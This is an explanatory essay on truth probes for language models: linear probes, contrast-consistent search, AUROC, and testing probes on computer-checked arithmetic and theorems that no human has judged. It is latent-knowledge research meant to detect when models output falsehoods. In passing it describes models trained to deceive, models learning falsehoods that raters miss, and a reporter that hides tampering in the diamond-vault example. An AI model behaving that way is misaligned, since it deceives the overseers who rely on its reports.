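# Testing truth probes with computer-checkable claims that no human has judged

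## Truth probes and the labels they learn from

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's output doesn't reliably reflect the information inside it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human text will reproduce common misconceptions, and that a model trained on human ratings can learn to write falsehoods the raters fail to catch. If the model's internal computations still carry information about truth, a probe might extract it without relying on the output.

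Truth probes work rather well on simple facts. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier built by Bürger and colleagues sorts unambiguous true and false statements with 94% accuracy from the internals of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. This result is hard to interpret because people also call the true statements in such a test true, and the model usually gets them right when asked, so the probe could be detecting what people call true or what the model would answer. One proposed solution is to test the probe on claims that a computer can check and that no human has judged, such as claims about the product of two very large numbers.

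### Hidden states

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long. This list is the hidden state at that layer and token position. In most current models, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the hidden state at "Paris" therefore can't depend on the word "France", while the one at the final full stop can reflect the whole statement. A single forward pass, meaning one run of the model over the text with no written reasoning, produces all of these hidden states.

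In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose which hidden state to probe by swapping hidden states between two runs. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:" and stored every hidden state. Then they ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", replaced one hidden state at a time with its stored counterpart, and measured how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The swap mattered in three places: over the city name, over the end of the statement with its full stop, and over the last words of the prompt. They trained their probes on the full stop. A probe on the last words of the prompt would have read the model's answer, because the hidden states there already encode the word the model is about to output.

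Burns and colleagues instead used the last token at the last layer for simplicity, though for some models they got better results from the middle layers.

### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

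Here $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. For a toy hidden state of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75, so the probe gives the statement a 75% chance of being true. Many versions add a constant $b$ to the sum, which moves the point where the score crosses one half. Because $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, researchers often call it a "truth direction".

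To train the probe, a researcher collects statements and labels them, with $y = 1$ for "The city of Paris is in France" and $y = 0$ for "The city of Paris is in China". The model processes each statement, the researcher saves the hidden state, and a standard optimiser looks for the weights that minimise

$$L(w) = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the probe's score for statement $i$. This is ordinary logistic regression, and the language model itself stays as it was. Marks and Tegmark also use a cruder recipe that needs no optimiser: average the hidden states of the true statements, subtract the average for the false ones, and take the difference as $w$.

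The label enters this loss only as a 0 or 1, with no record of why a statement got that label. The probes in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) have the same form, a sigmoid of a weighted sum, but they are trained to predict whether the model outputs True or False under a given instruction, which may be an instruction to deceive. Since the formula is the same, only the labels make them probes for the model's output.

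A probe's accuracy on new statements from its training dataset is weak evidence of what it has learned. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. It reached 82.28% on held-out TruthfulQA items but averaged 54.44% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%, so most of what it had learned was specific to TruthfulQA. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen kinds of task to about 70%, which is still well below 82% but is better evidence that the probe had learned something shared across datasets.

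### AUROC

Accuracy depends on a cut-off, usually 0.5, and the cut-off that suits the training data may not suit the test data. Researchers therefore often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one.

Suppose a probe scores three true claims at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a true claim with a false one. The true claim scores higher in every pair except 0.4 with 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies only four of the six claims correctly. Lowering every score by 0.2 could change this accuracy but not the AUROC.

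An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups but has them the wrong way round. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B tasks such as "What is 7+6?" together with a formatting instruction, for example to answer in square brackets. They filled in either the right answer in the wrong format or a wrong answer in the right format. A probe trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary scored 0.105, so it ranked the wrong answer higher about nine times in ten. In its training data the user had asked for a fact, so a true statement was also the compliant one. The probe seems to have learned compliance at least as much as truth. A probe trained on a mix that included cases where the instruction required a false answer scored 1.000 on the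 same test. The researchers had designed that mix with the confound in mind, so the perfect score is no great surprise, but both probes are linear and the gap between them comes mainly from the training data.

### Contrast-consistent search

If labels cause the ambiguity, an obvious idea is to do without them. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that behaves as truth should under negation. For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS builds one text ending in "Yes", called $x^+$, and one ending in "No", called $x^-$. Exactly one of the two is right, but CCS is given no labels showing which.

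The hidden states of $x^+$ and $x^-$ differ in an uninteresting way as well, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that simply detected the final word would satisfy every requirement below. CCS therefore subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from all the "Yes" texts, and likewise for "No", before it fits a linear probe $p$ to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\left[\, p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-)) \,\right]^2 + \min\{\, p(x^+),\, p(x^-) \,\}^2$$

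The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own it would accept a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The second part, the confidence term, penalises that by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. Some sample values:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
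| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The top two rows have the same loss and give opposite answers. CCS can sort statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is the true one, so someone has to set the sign afterwards. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels. They also sketched a way to set the sign without labels. If statements A and B fall in different groups, one of them is false, so "A and B" is false, and the group containing that conjunction must be the false one. This works only if the model handles conjunctions properly.

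CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a supervised probe gave 83.7%. CCS's accuracy was surprising for a method that uses no labels, and it raised the hope that CCS finds what the model has learned about the world rather than what human labellers think.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss gives no such guarantee. For any yes-no property $h$ of the questions, one can define a probe by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two values add up to one, so the consistency term vanishes, and one of them is zero, so the confidence term vanishes too. The property could be truth, what most people believe, or whether the question contains the letter q. This proves only that such probes exist, so Farquhar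 and colleagues used film reviews to test whether training finds them. They told the model Chinchilla-70B that Alice is an expert whose answers everybody copies. They also told it either that she thinks the review is positive or that she thinks it is negative, choosing between the two at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

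The prompt strongly emphasizes Alice's opinion, and for one instruction-tuned model the researchers had to repeat it several times to get a similarly clear result. Real datasets rarely contain a character like Alice, but they do contain many statements about which people hold opinions, so the worry remains.

### Three candidates for what a probe reads

A statement can be labeled by whether it is true, by the human verdict (what people say or would say about it), or by the model's own answer (what it outputs when asked whether the statement is true). All three labels are the same for "The city of Paris is in France", and they agree on almost every statement in an ordinary dataset. If they agree on every statement, a probe has the same training loss, accuracy and AUROC whichever label is used. A perfect score is then equally good evidence that the probe tracks any one of the three, and adding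 more statements of the same kind would not change that.

Careful data collection makes it harder to tell whether a probe tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to understand, and when they borrowed a human-labelled dataset, they dropped the items on which the labellers disagreed. In their persona tests, von Klinski and colleagues dropped questions where the model's default answer departed from the facts. These choices were reasonable, since neither group was trying to measure how much the models know, but the discarded items are the ones that could have separated these possibilities. Marks and Tegmark could rule out that their probes merely track probable text, because many of their negated statements are true but improbable. However, they say they cannot separate truth from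 "commonly believed".

The alternatives are also plausible. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. For text that people wrote, that seems much closer to a human verdict than to truth. There is also some evidence that a model's own answer can differ from what its hidden states encode. *Not One Belief* (2026) credits Orgad and colleagues with showing that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before their questions, which lowered the direct accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9% but barely changed the accuracy of CCS (82.1% before, 83.8% after). They found much the same effect when the added answers were correct, though, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because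 it was unfamiliar text, not because it misled the model.

Telling the candidates apart requires a statement on which they disagree. The table compares four kinds of statement. The entries for the model's own answer are expectations for a capable current model, not measurements.

| Statement | Truth | Human verdict | Own answer | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact: "The city of Paris is in France." | True | True | True | Nothing |
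| Common misconception: "People use only ten percent of their brains." | False | Often "true" | Probably "false" | Popular verdict from the other two |
| Disputed claim: "One poet composed both the Iliad and the Odyssey." | Not settled | Split | Could be either | Nothing, for lack of a label |
| Unjudged product: "7,384,519 × 2,961,073 = 21,866,099,828,887." | True | None given | Could be either | Truth from human verdict, and from own answer if the model is wrong |

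Common misconceptions can expose a probe that follows popular opinion, but not one that follows educated opinion. Marks and Tegmark list "widely believed" and "educated people believe" as separate notions, and on the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, educated opinion agrees with the facts. The training data contains plenty of articles debunking the myth, so a probe that scores it as false may be tracking either truth or what well-informed people write. Human verdicts do diverge on disputed claims, but nobody can say which score would be correct.

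A computer can label a claim about the product immediately, and the probe has no popular or educated human verdict to repeat. It is harder to rule out that the probe is tracking the model's own answer. If the model gets the product right, its answer still matches the truth. If it gets the product wrong, the two differ, but the hidden state may not contain the correct result for a probe to find.

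## The argument for using claims no human has judged

Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, made the basic argument in December 2022. He considered a future language model with more knowledge than any person, but still trained to predict human text. Such a model would probably represent what a human would say about a statement, because that helps it predict what people write next. It might also represent whether the statement is true. Both features would give opposite values for a statement and its negation, so CCS could find either one, and someone would have to work out which.

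Burns suggested comparing the two features on questions that the model can answer and people can't. A feature for what a human would say should give probabilities near 0.5 on these questions, because the human doesn't know the answers, while a feature for the model's belief (what its hidden states encode as true, whatever it outputs) should give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researcher can then keep the feature with probabilities close to 0 or 1 without knowing the right answers.

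He guessed that the models of the time had only something like the human feature, and he did not claim they would pass. He also said the CCS results did not show that anyone could tell a model's beliefs from what a human would say.

Testing probes on a wider range of ordinary statements also doesn't show whether they detect truth or widely accepted belief. The probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) were trained only on simple statements, yet they worked on logical transformations of those statements and on question answering. The researchers still think such probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth. That seems right, since negating or combining statements changes a well-informed person's verdicts in the same way it changes whether the statements are true.

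### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described the same ambiguity, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor takes the first part of a camera recording and a sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the recording. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. The predictor must represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, but the video doesn't show it.

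The obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, and they stick to cases simple enough that they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do well on this training data:

- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
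- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as the answer.

The two reporters give identical answers wherever people judge correctly, so they have identical loss. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake. The difference appears only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, in which case the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

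A truth probe is far simpler than a reporter, but a probe that follows human judgement has the same fault as a human simulator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses these terms for language models, to motivate a method that trains a model under evaluators of varying quality in the hope that it will behave at deployment in the way suited to an ideal evaluator.

Christiano and colleagues also considered fixing this by finding labels that reflect what happened rather than what a person thinks happened. In one of their proposals, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the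 direct translator gets it right.

Their counterexample is a reporter that imitates a better observer, who patiently checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter fits the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it would miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

With computed labels, a computer replaces the operator, but the counterexample still partly applies. A person with paper and enough time could multiply 7,384,519 by 2,961,073, and a probe that tracked this person's conclusion would match the truth. The test can rule out imitation of verdicts that people have given or would give at a glance, but not imitation of an ideally patient human, so what the test shows depends on how "unjudged" is defined. This problem is less serious for arithmetic than for the vault, because the model would have to get the product right to simulate someone who gets it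 right.

Christiano and colleagues wanted better labels for training the reporter, but a researcher who wants to learn what an existing truth probe has picked up should train it on ordinary statements and use the computed claims only for testing. A probe trained on labelled products might find some feature specific to products. We would then learn little from a high score about the direction that separates "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in China".

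### The argument in premises

For computed claims, the argument has four premises:

1. No human verdict on the claim exists.
2. A feature for human verdict therefore carries no information about whether the claim is true.
3. The model represents whether the claim is true.
4. No other cue separates the true claims from the false ones.

If a probe then ranks true claims above false ones more often than chance would allow, it is reading something other than human verdict.

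The reasoning is easy to write out. Let $T$ be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Let $V$ be the model's internal estimate of the human verdict, and let $C$ stand for the cheap cues in the text, such as its length or its last digit. Suppose the probe's score $S$ depends only on $V$ and $C$, and that $V$ and $C$ together are independent of $T$. The scores of true and false claims then have the same distribution:

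$$P(S \le s \mid T = 1) = P(S \le s \mid T = 0) \quad \text{for every } s$$

Write $S_1$ for the score of a random true claim and $S_0$ for that of a random false one, and count a tie as half. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S_1 = S_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An AUROC reliably above one half means that some assumption is wrong. Under premises 2 and 4, $V$ and $C$ are uninformative, so the remaining possibility is that the score depends on something else that is informative about truth. $C$ must include only cues that are easy to compute, because the full text of an arithmetic claim determines whether it is true. Working that out from the text takes a multiplication, though, and a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. If the easy cues are gone, the language model must have done the computation.

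Premise 3 isn't needed for this inference, because a good score, given premises 2 and 4, is itself evidence that the model represents something about the claim's truth. Premise 3 matters when the score is poor. If the model never computed the product, even a perfect truth probe has nothing to detect and scores 0.5, as a probe for human verdict would. A high score can therefore count against the human-verdict reading, but a score of 0.5 supports that reading only if the researcher has separate evidence that the model represented the answers.

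The weakest step is probably the one from premise 1 to premise 2, because the model may correctly predict what a human would say about a claim that no human has judged. For example, changing the last digit of the product above from 7 to 4 gives a false claim that no human has judged. But anyone who multiplies 9 by 3 can see that the product must end in 7, so a feature for what a human would say could correctly be low. The test therefore needs matched pairs, each made up of a true and a false claim that have the same surface form and that no quick check can tell apart. Matching also helps with premise 4, because the model can often do the same quick checks as a person without finding the whole product.

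"Better than chance" also needs a number. If a useless probe scores $m$ true and $n$ false claims, with no ties, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m + n + 1}{12\,mn}}$$

With 200 claims of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC at chance is about 0.029, so a score of 0.53 is only weak evidence that a probe does better than chance. With 2,000 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.009, and a score of 0.53 is hard to explain as luck.

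For CCS, the researcher also has to set the sign, which determines whether a high score means true or false, beforehand on ordinary statements. If the researcher instead chose whichever sign did better on the computed claims, even a useless probe would never score below 0.5, and it would average about 0.52 with 200 claims of each kind.

### Testing confidence and testing accuracy

Burns's proposal and the argument from computed labels involve different tests. Burns proposes a **confidence test**, which measures how far the scores are from 0.5 on claims that people can't evaluate. It needs no labels, so in principle it works on questions that no computer can settle. The **accuracy test** uses labels from a computer to measure whether true claims score above false ones, so it works only where such labels exist.

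An early critic of Burns objected that a simulated human might be confident and wrong. People who think they have all the relevant information are often sure of their answers, even when someone has deceived them or they have missed a subtle fact. On such questions, a feature for what a human would say would be far from 50/50, and researchers using the confidence test would mistake it for the model's belief. Burns replied that researchers are free to choose examples for this step on which people have no real opinion. The critic conceded that this might work.

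The reply works for real people, but the probe reads the model's picture of people, which may include opinions that real people don't have. Someone who sees "7,384,519 × 2,961,073 = 21,866,099,828,887" in a document will usually assume that the writer used a calculator. Much of the arithmetic in a model's training text is probably correct as well. A simulated human might therefore confidently accept any neatly stated calculation, including this one.

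The accuracy test still works if the simulated human accepts everything, because the true and false claims then get the same score, every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. It also works if the simulated human makes firm guesses at random. The table uses made-up scores to compare five probes on a large set of matched pairs.

| What the probe follows | Scores on unjudged claims | Confidence test | AUROC |
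|---|---|---|---|
| A human who admits ignorance | All 0.50 | Fails | 0.5 |
| A human who accepts any neat sum | All 0.95 | Passes | 0.5 |
| A human who guesses firmly | 0.95 or 0.05 at random | Passes | About 0.5 |
| Truth, with well-scaled scores | True 0.95, false 0.05 | Passes | 1.0 |
| Truth, with compressed scores | True 0.55, false 0.52 | Fails | 1.0 |

The firm guesser resembles a counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. After publishing the report on the diamond, the centre offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter. Some proposals would have rewarded reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a convincing fake. The centre objected that a human simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed, pick a possible world consistent with the video, and describe that world.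 Its answers could then vary by any amount without being more truthful. Confidence has the same weakness as variability, because a reporter can be confident without being right.

The last row matters because a probe's raw scores can shift when the text around a statement changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trains a truth probe on plain statements and applies it to the same kind of statement inside a chat format. The probe still separated true from false, but the overall level of its scores moved, so the researchers reported gaps between scores rather than raw scores. A long multiplication differs from the training data far more than a familiar statement in a chat format does. Such a shift could easily lead a researcher who relied on confidence to reject a good probe or accept a bad one, whereas a constant shift does not change the AUROC.

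The drawback of looking only at rank is that tiny differences can raise the AUROC. Suppose the feature for human verdict varies between 0.49 and 0.51 and is slightly higher when the product looks about the right size. The confidence test would correctly count this as ignorance, but the AUROC could rise well above 0.5 if the false products tend to be the wrong size. The accuracy test is therefore more robust than the confidence test to an overconfident simulated human, but more sensitive to badly matched claims.

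The accuracy test is clearly the better choice for computed claims, and a researcher can report confidence alongside it. But Burns was ultimately interested in questions that nobody has labels for, and the accuracy test can't be used on those. Computed claims can only check whether a method works on questions whose answers are available.

### How a model might represent what people don't know

Any test has little chance of success unless the model represents truth in a form that the probe can find. Burns argued that it would. If a prompt contains a series of very hard questions with correct answers, a good predictor of text should continue with correct answers to similar questions, provided it knows them. To do so, it has to track whether the text so far is true, much as it tracks whether a film review is favourable. Truth would then be a useful feature even where no human knows the answer.

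Burns also saw that this could fail if a model had superhuman knowledge but did not connect it to sentences. He compared this to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose concepts go beyond human ones but have no link to language. In arithmetic, a model might multiply two numbers correctly when asked, yet not check a finished equation that it merely reads. Burns thought suitable prompting or a change in training could probably fix this.

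Paul Christiano, first author on the diamond report, agreed that a good predictor would continue with correct answers, but he was less sure that the model would represent truth simply once it understood things that people don't. A probe trained on human-labelled statements tends towards the simplest function of the hidden state that fits the labels. That function may well be truth if truth lies along one direction for all statements. But if truth lies along one direction only for familiar facts and is spread out in some complicated way elsewhere, the same training could produce a probe that works on cities and fails on products.

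Burns and Christiano gave fairly similar estimates. Burns gave his hypothesis about a 75–80% chance of being true, in large part because it allowed for prompting or retraining the model. Christiano thought it more likely than not to hold, at least for some time after models pass human level, and considered testing it a priority. Neither estimate rests on measurements of models more capable than people, so both are best read as a record of how open the question was.

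Christiano also thought that rival features would not be a big problem if truth had a very simple representation, because calculating an answer that merely looks true is much harder than applying a linear probe. A linear probe certainly can't simulate a person by itself, but it is useful for a language model to work out what people would say, and it may do so during its own computation. If the result lies along a separate direction, a linear probe can read it as easily as it reads truth. The simplicity of the probe therefore doesn't settle whether it has found truth or what people would say.

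Researchers also disagreed about how many rival features there are. Burns expected a model to keep track of only a few truth-like features, perhaps what a human would say, what the model itself believes and what a misaligned AI system would say. Picking one out of three takes less than two bits of information, and ten bits would be enough to pick one out of 1,024. Sceptics answered that language models are good at playing roles, so a model might represent the outlooks of hundreds of characters who agree on most things and disagree in complicated ways on the rest.

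A simple construction shows how much worse the count could be. Suppose a model stores $d$ unrelated facts, each on its own coordinate, with +1 when a statement asserts the fact and −1 when it denies it. Suppose also that a probe's weight on each coordinate can be either +1 or −1. Every such probe gives each fact and its denial opposite scores, which is all that negation requires. There are $2^d$ of these probes, which means 8 for three facts, 1,024 for ten, and over a million for twenty. Only one of them gets every fact right. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues about the CCS loss supports the same conclusion.

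One reply was that a network of limited size can't compute exponentially many useful features. That is plausible, but the difficulty remains because a direction can satisfy the negation rule without being useful to the model. Real models also don't store facts this neatly, so $2^d$ illustrates a risk of the method but isn't a realistic estimate.

The accuracy test is fairly good at distinguishing truth from the opinions of many different characters. A socialist and a conservative may disagree about taxation, but neither has a view on a fourteen-digit product, so features for their opinions should both score about 0.5. But no arithmetic claim can distinguish truth from the verdicts of characters who would get the product right, such as a careful mathematician or someone with a calculator.

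Having many candidates also creates a statistical problem. If a researcher tries 1,000 independent useless probes on 200 true and 200 false claims, the best one will typically have an AUROC of about 0.59. The researcher therefore has to choose the probe first and then test it on fresh claims.

### Comparison with common misconceptions

An older way to separate truth from human judgment is to use common misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions about them in 38 categories. The questions target "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces.

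Lin and colleagues contrast this with an arithmetic error. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643, it answered 14812. Nobody believes that wrong answer, so the model didn't learn it from people. It hadn't learned to multiply. The two kinds of test differ in the same way. Human text makes the model more likely to give a particular false answer about a misconception, but large products have no popular answer, and the model may be unable to find the right one.

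The main advantage of testing a probe on misconceptions is that its errors are informative. If each popular falsehood is paired with its correction, a probe that follows popular opinion will rank the falsehood higher, so its AUROC should be close to 0. Guessing would give 0.5, and tracking truth would give a score close to 1. On unjudged claims, the probe that follows popular opinion would score 0.5, as would a truth probe in a model that can't multiply, so the score wouldn't distinguish them.

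But as with the ten-percent myth, a probe that tracks educated opinion would also pass, because people have written the corrections too. Each TruthfulQA question comes with reference answers and a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page. Lin and colleagues say their standard for truth is similar to that of Wikipedia or scientific articles. When they gave one person internet access and about two minutes per question, 94% of the person's answers were true.

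Some of the labels also depend on editorial judgement. *DISCO* (2025) describes a later version of TruthfulQA with 791 questions, from which the original researchers had removed outdated items. One question is about which company makes the objectively best razor, and the correct answer is that there is no objectively correct answer. That is sensible, but establishing it requires human judgement. Calculating the product of two numbers requires no such judgement, and the result doesn't go out of date.

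Wen, Ankner and colleagues show in *Unsupervised Elicitation* how accessible the corrections already are. Their method has a model label the data itself, searching for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that follow simple logical rules, such as never marking two different answers to one question as correct. The model then trains on those labels. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 did as well with this method as with the dataset's own labels, and better than with labels from crowdworkers. So the method recovers more than the opinions of ordinary labellers, though it could still be recovering educated opinion. Wen and colleagues also say that the method can't elicit concepts that aren't salient to the model, and the truth of a long multiplication may well not be salient.

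There is some evidence that models distinguish truth from what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines falsehoods that people of past eras accepted. A probe that separates era-believed statements from era-false ones was almost at right angles to the truth probe, which counts against the idea that a truth probe only detects whether somebody believes a statement. But modern writers have explained at length why those beliefs were mistaken, so the truth probe could still be tracking their judgment. The researchers also warn that it may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

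The two kinds of test work best together. A probe for popular opinion should score far below 0.5 on misconceptions. A probe for educated opinion should score well on misconceptions and fall to 0.5 on unjudged claims. A probe for truth should score well on both, if the model knows the answers.

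## What it means that no human has judged a claim

The argument's first premise is that no human has judged the claim. This can mean at least four things, each of which rules out a different explanation of a probe's success.

| Sense of "unjudged" | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded | Nobody has written down whether the claim is true | The probe repeats a verdict from the training text |
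| Unclear at a glance | A reader can't tell within a few seconds | The probe follows a reader's quick opinion |
| Beyond a day's work | Nobody could settle it in a day with a pencil | The probe follows what a diligent person would conclude |
| Beyond unaided people | Nobody could settle it at all without a computer | The probe follows what any unaided person would conclude, however patient |

The three conditions about difficulty get stricter in order, so a claim that people can't judge unaided is also one they can't judge in a day's work or at a glance. Whether anyone has recorded a claim is separate from how hard it is to judge. Probably nobody had ever written "48,213,907 is odd", but anyone can tell from the last digit that it's true. And thousands of people can assert a theorem that none of them could check unaided.

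A claim about the product of two random eight-digit numbers is almost certainly unrecorded. It is also unclear at a glance, provided that the false version passes quick checks such as the last digit. But it isn't beyond a day's work, because a careful person would get the right answer by long multiplication in perhaps a quarter of an hour, using 64 single-digit multiplications and some addition. A probe that ranks such claims correctly could therefore still be tracking what the patient human described earlier would judge to be true.

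### Real and idealised judges

Longer factors take more work to multiply by hand. At three seconds for each single-digit multiplication, a person can do 9,600 in an eight-hour day, enough to multiply two factors of about 98 digits. Two factors of a thousand digits would take more than a hundred days. A researcher could add digits until a claim took more than a day to check by hand, but the language model would probably fail on much shorter factors than the person would.

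Real people also make slips. Suppose someone gets one step in a thousand wrong and doesn't check the work. Over 64 steps, the chance of a correct result is about 94%, but over 9,600 steps it is about 1 in 15,000. Someone who multiplies two 100-digit numbers this way will almost always get a wrong product, and will then reject the claim whether it is true or false. A probe that followed this person's verdicts would have an AUROC of about 0.5. Only someone who never slips would judge these claims correctly, and that person's verdicts would always match the truth.

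A human with enough patience and care would judge any arithmetic claim correctly, because the statement contains everything needed to settle it. In the diamond vault of Christiano and colleagues, even a perfectly careful observer can miss the tampering. A probe might therefore match the truth on every product and still follow the mistaken observer in the vault. Testing on longer numbers can't expose such a probe, because longer numbers only add work, but the observer in the vault lacks evidence.

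### A theorem whose proof nobody has read

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be sorted into two groups so that neither group contains all three numbers of a triple, and that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

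There are about $10^{2355}$ ways to sort 7,825 numbers into two groups, far too many to try one by one. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million parts and gave each to a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to satisfy a list of yes-no constraints or proves that none exists. The search took about 35,000 processor hours, and checking the proof took about 16,000 more. The full proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues write that such proofs are "a giant heap of random information" to a human reader.

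A person can at least follow the last step. 7,825 belongs to the triples (625, 7,800, 7,825) and (5,180, 5,865, 7,825). In every successful sorting of the numbers up to 7,824, 625 and 7,800 are in one group and 5,180 and 5,865 are in the other, so 7,825 completes a triple whichever group it joins. But it took a computer to establish that these four numbers are always split this way.

As far as anyone knows, people cannot establish the claim about 7,825 unaided, but people have still judged it. Heule and colleagues published it as a theorem, and others can assert it on their authority. Philosophers call this kind of ground for belief testimony. People accept the result because they trust its source, which here is a chain of programs and the people who wrote and ran them. Some of the programs are easy to inspect. The one that translates the problem into constraints, for example, has only 19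 lines of code.

This makes the theorem a poor test of a truth probe. A model trained on text about the result can represent it as something people call true without doing any of the mathematics. An obscure problem of the same kind would be a much better test if a computer has settled it and nobody has published the answer.

The other half of the theorem is easier to check if someone supplies a successful sorting of the numbers up to 7,824. A person then only has to look through the 9,465 triples in that range and confirm that none lies entirely in one group, which takes a little over three working days at ten seconds per triple. Without the sorting, the person would have to find one, which is much harder. The difficulty of judging a claim therefore depends on what else the judge is given, and a researcher who calls a claim "beyond unaided people" should say what help the imagined people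 have.

### Machine-written mathematics

Testimony also matters for mathematics that AI systems write. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

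Few people have read much of this work. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

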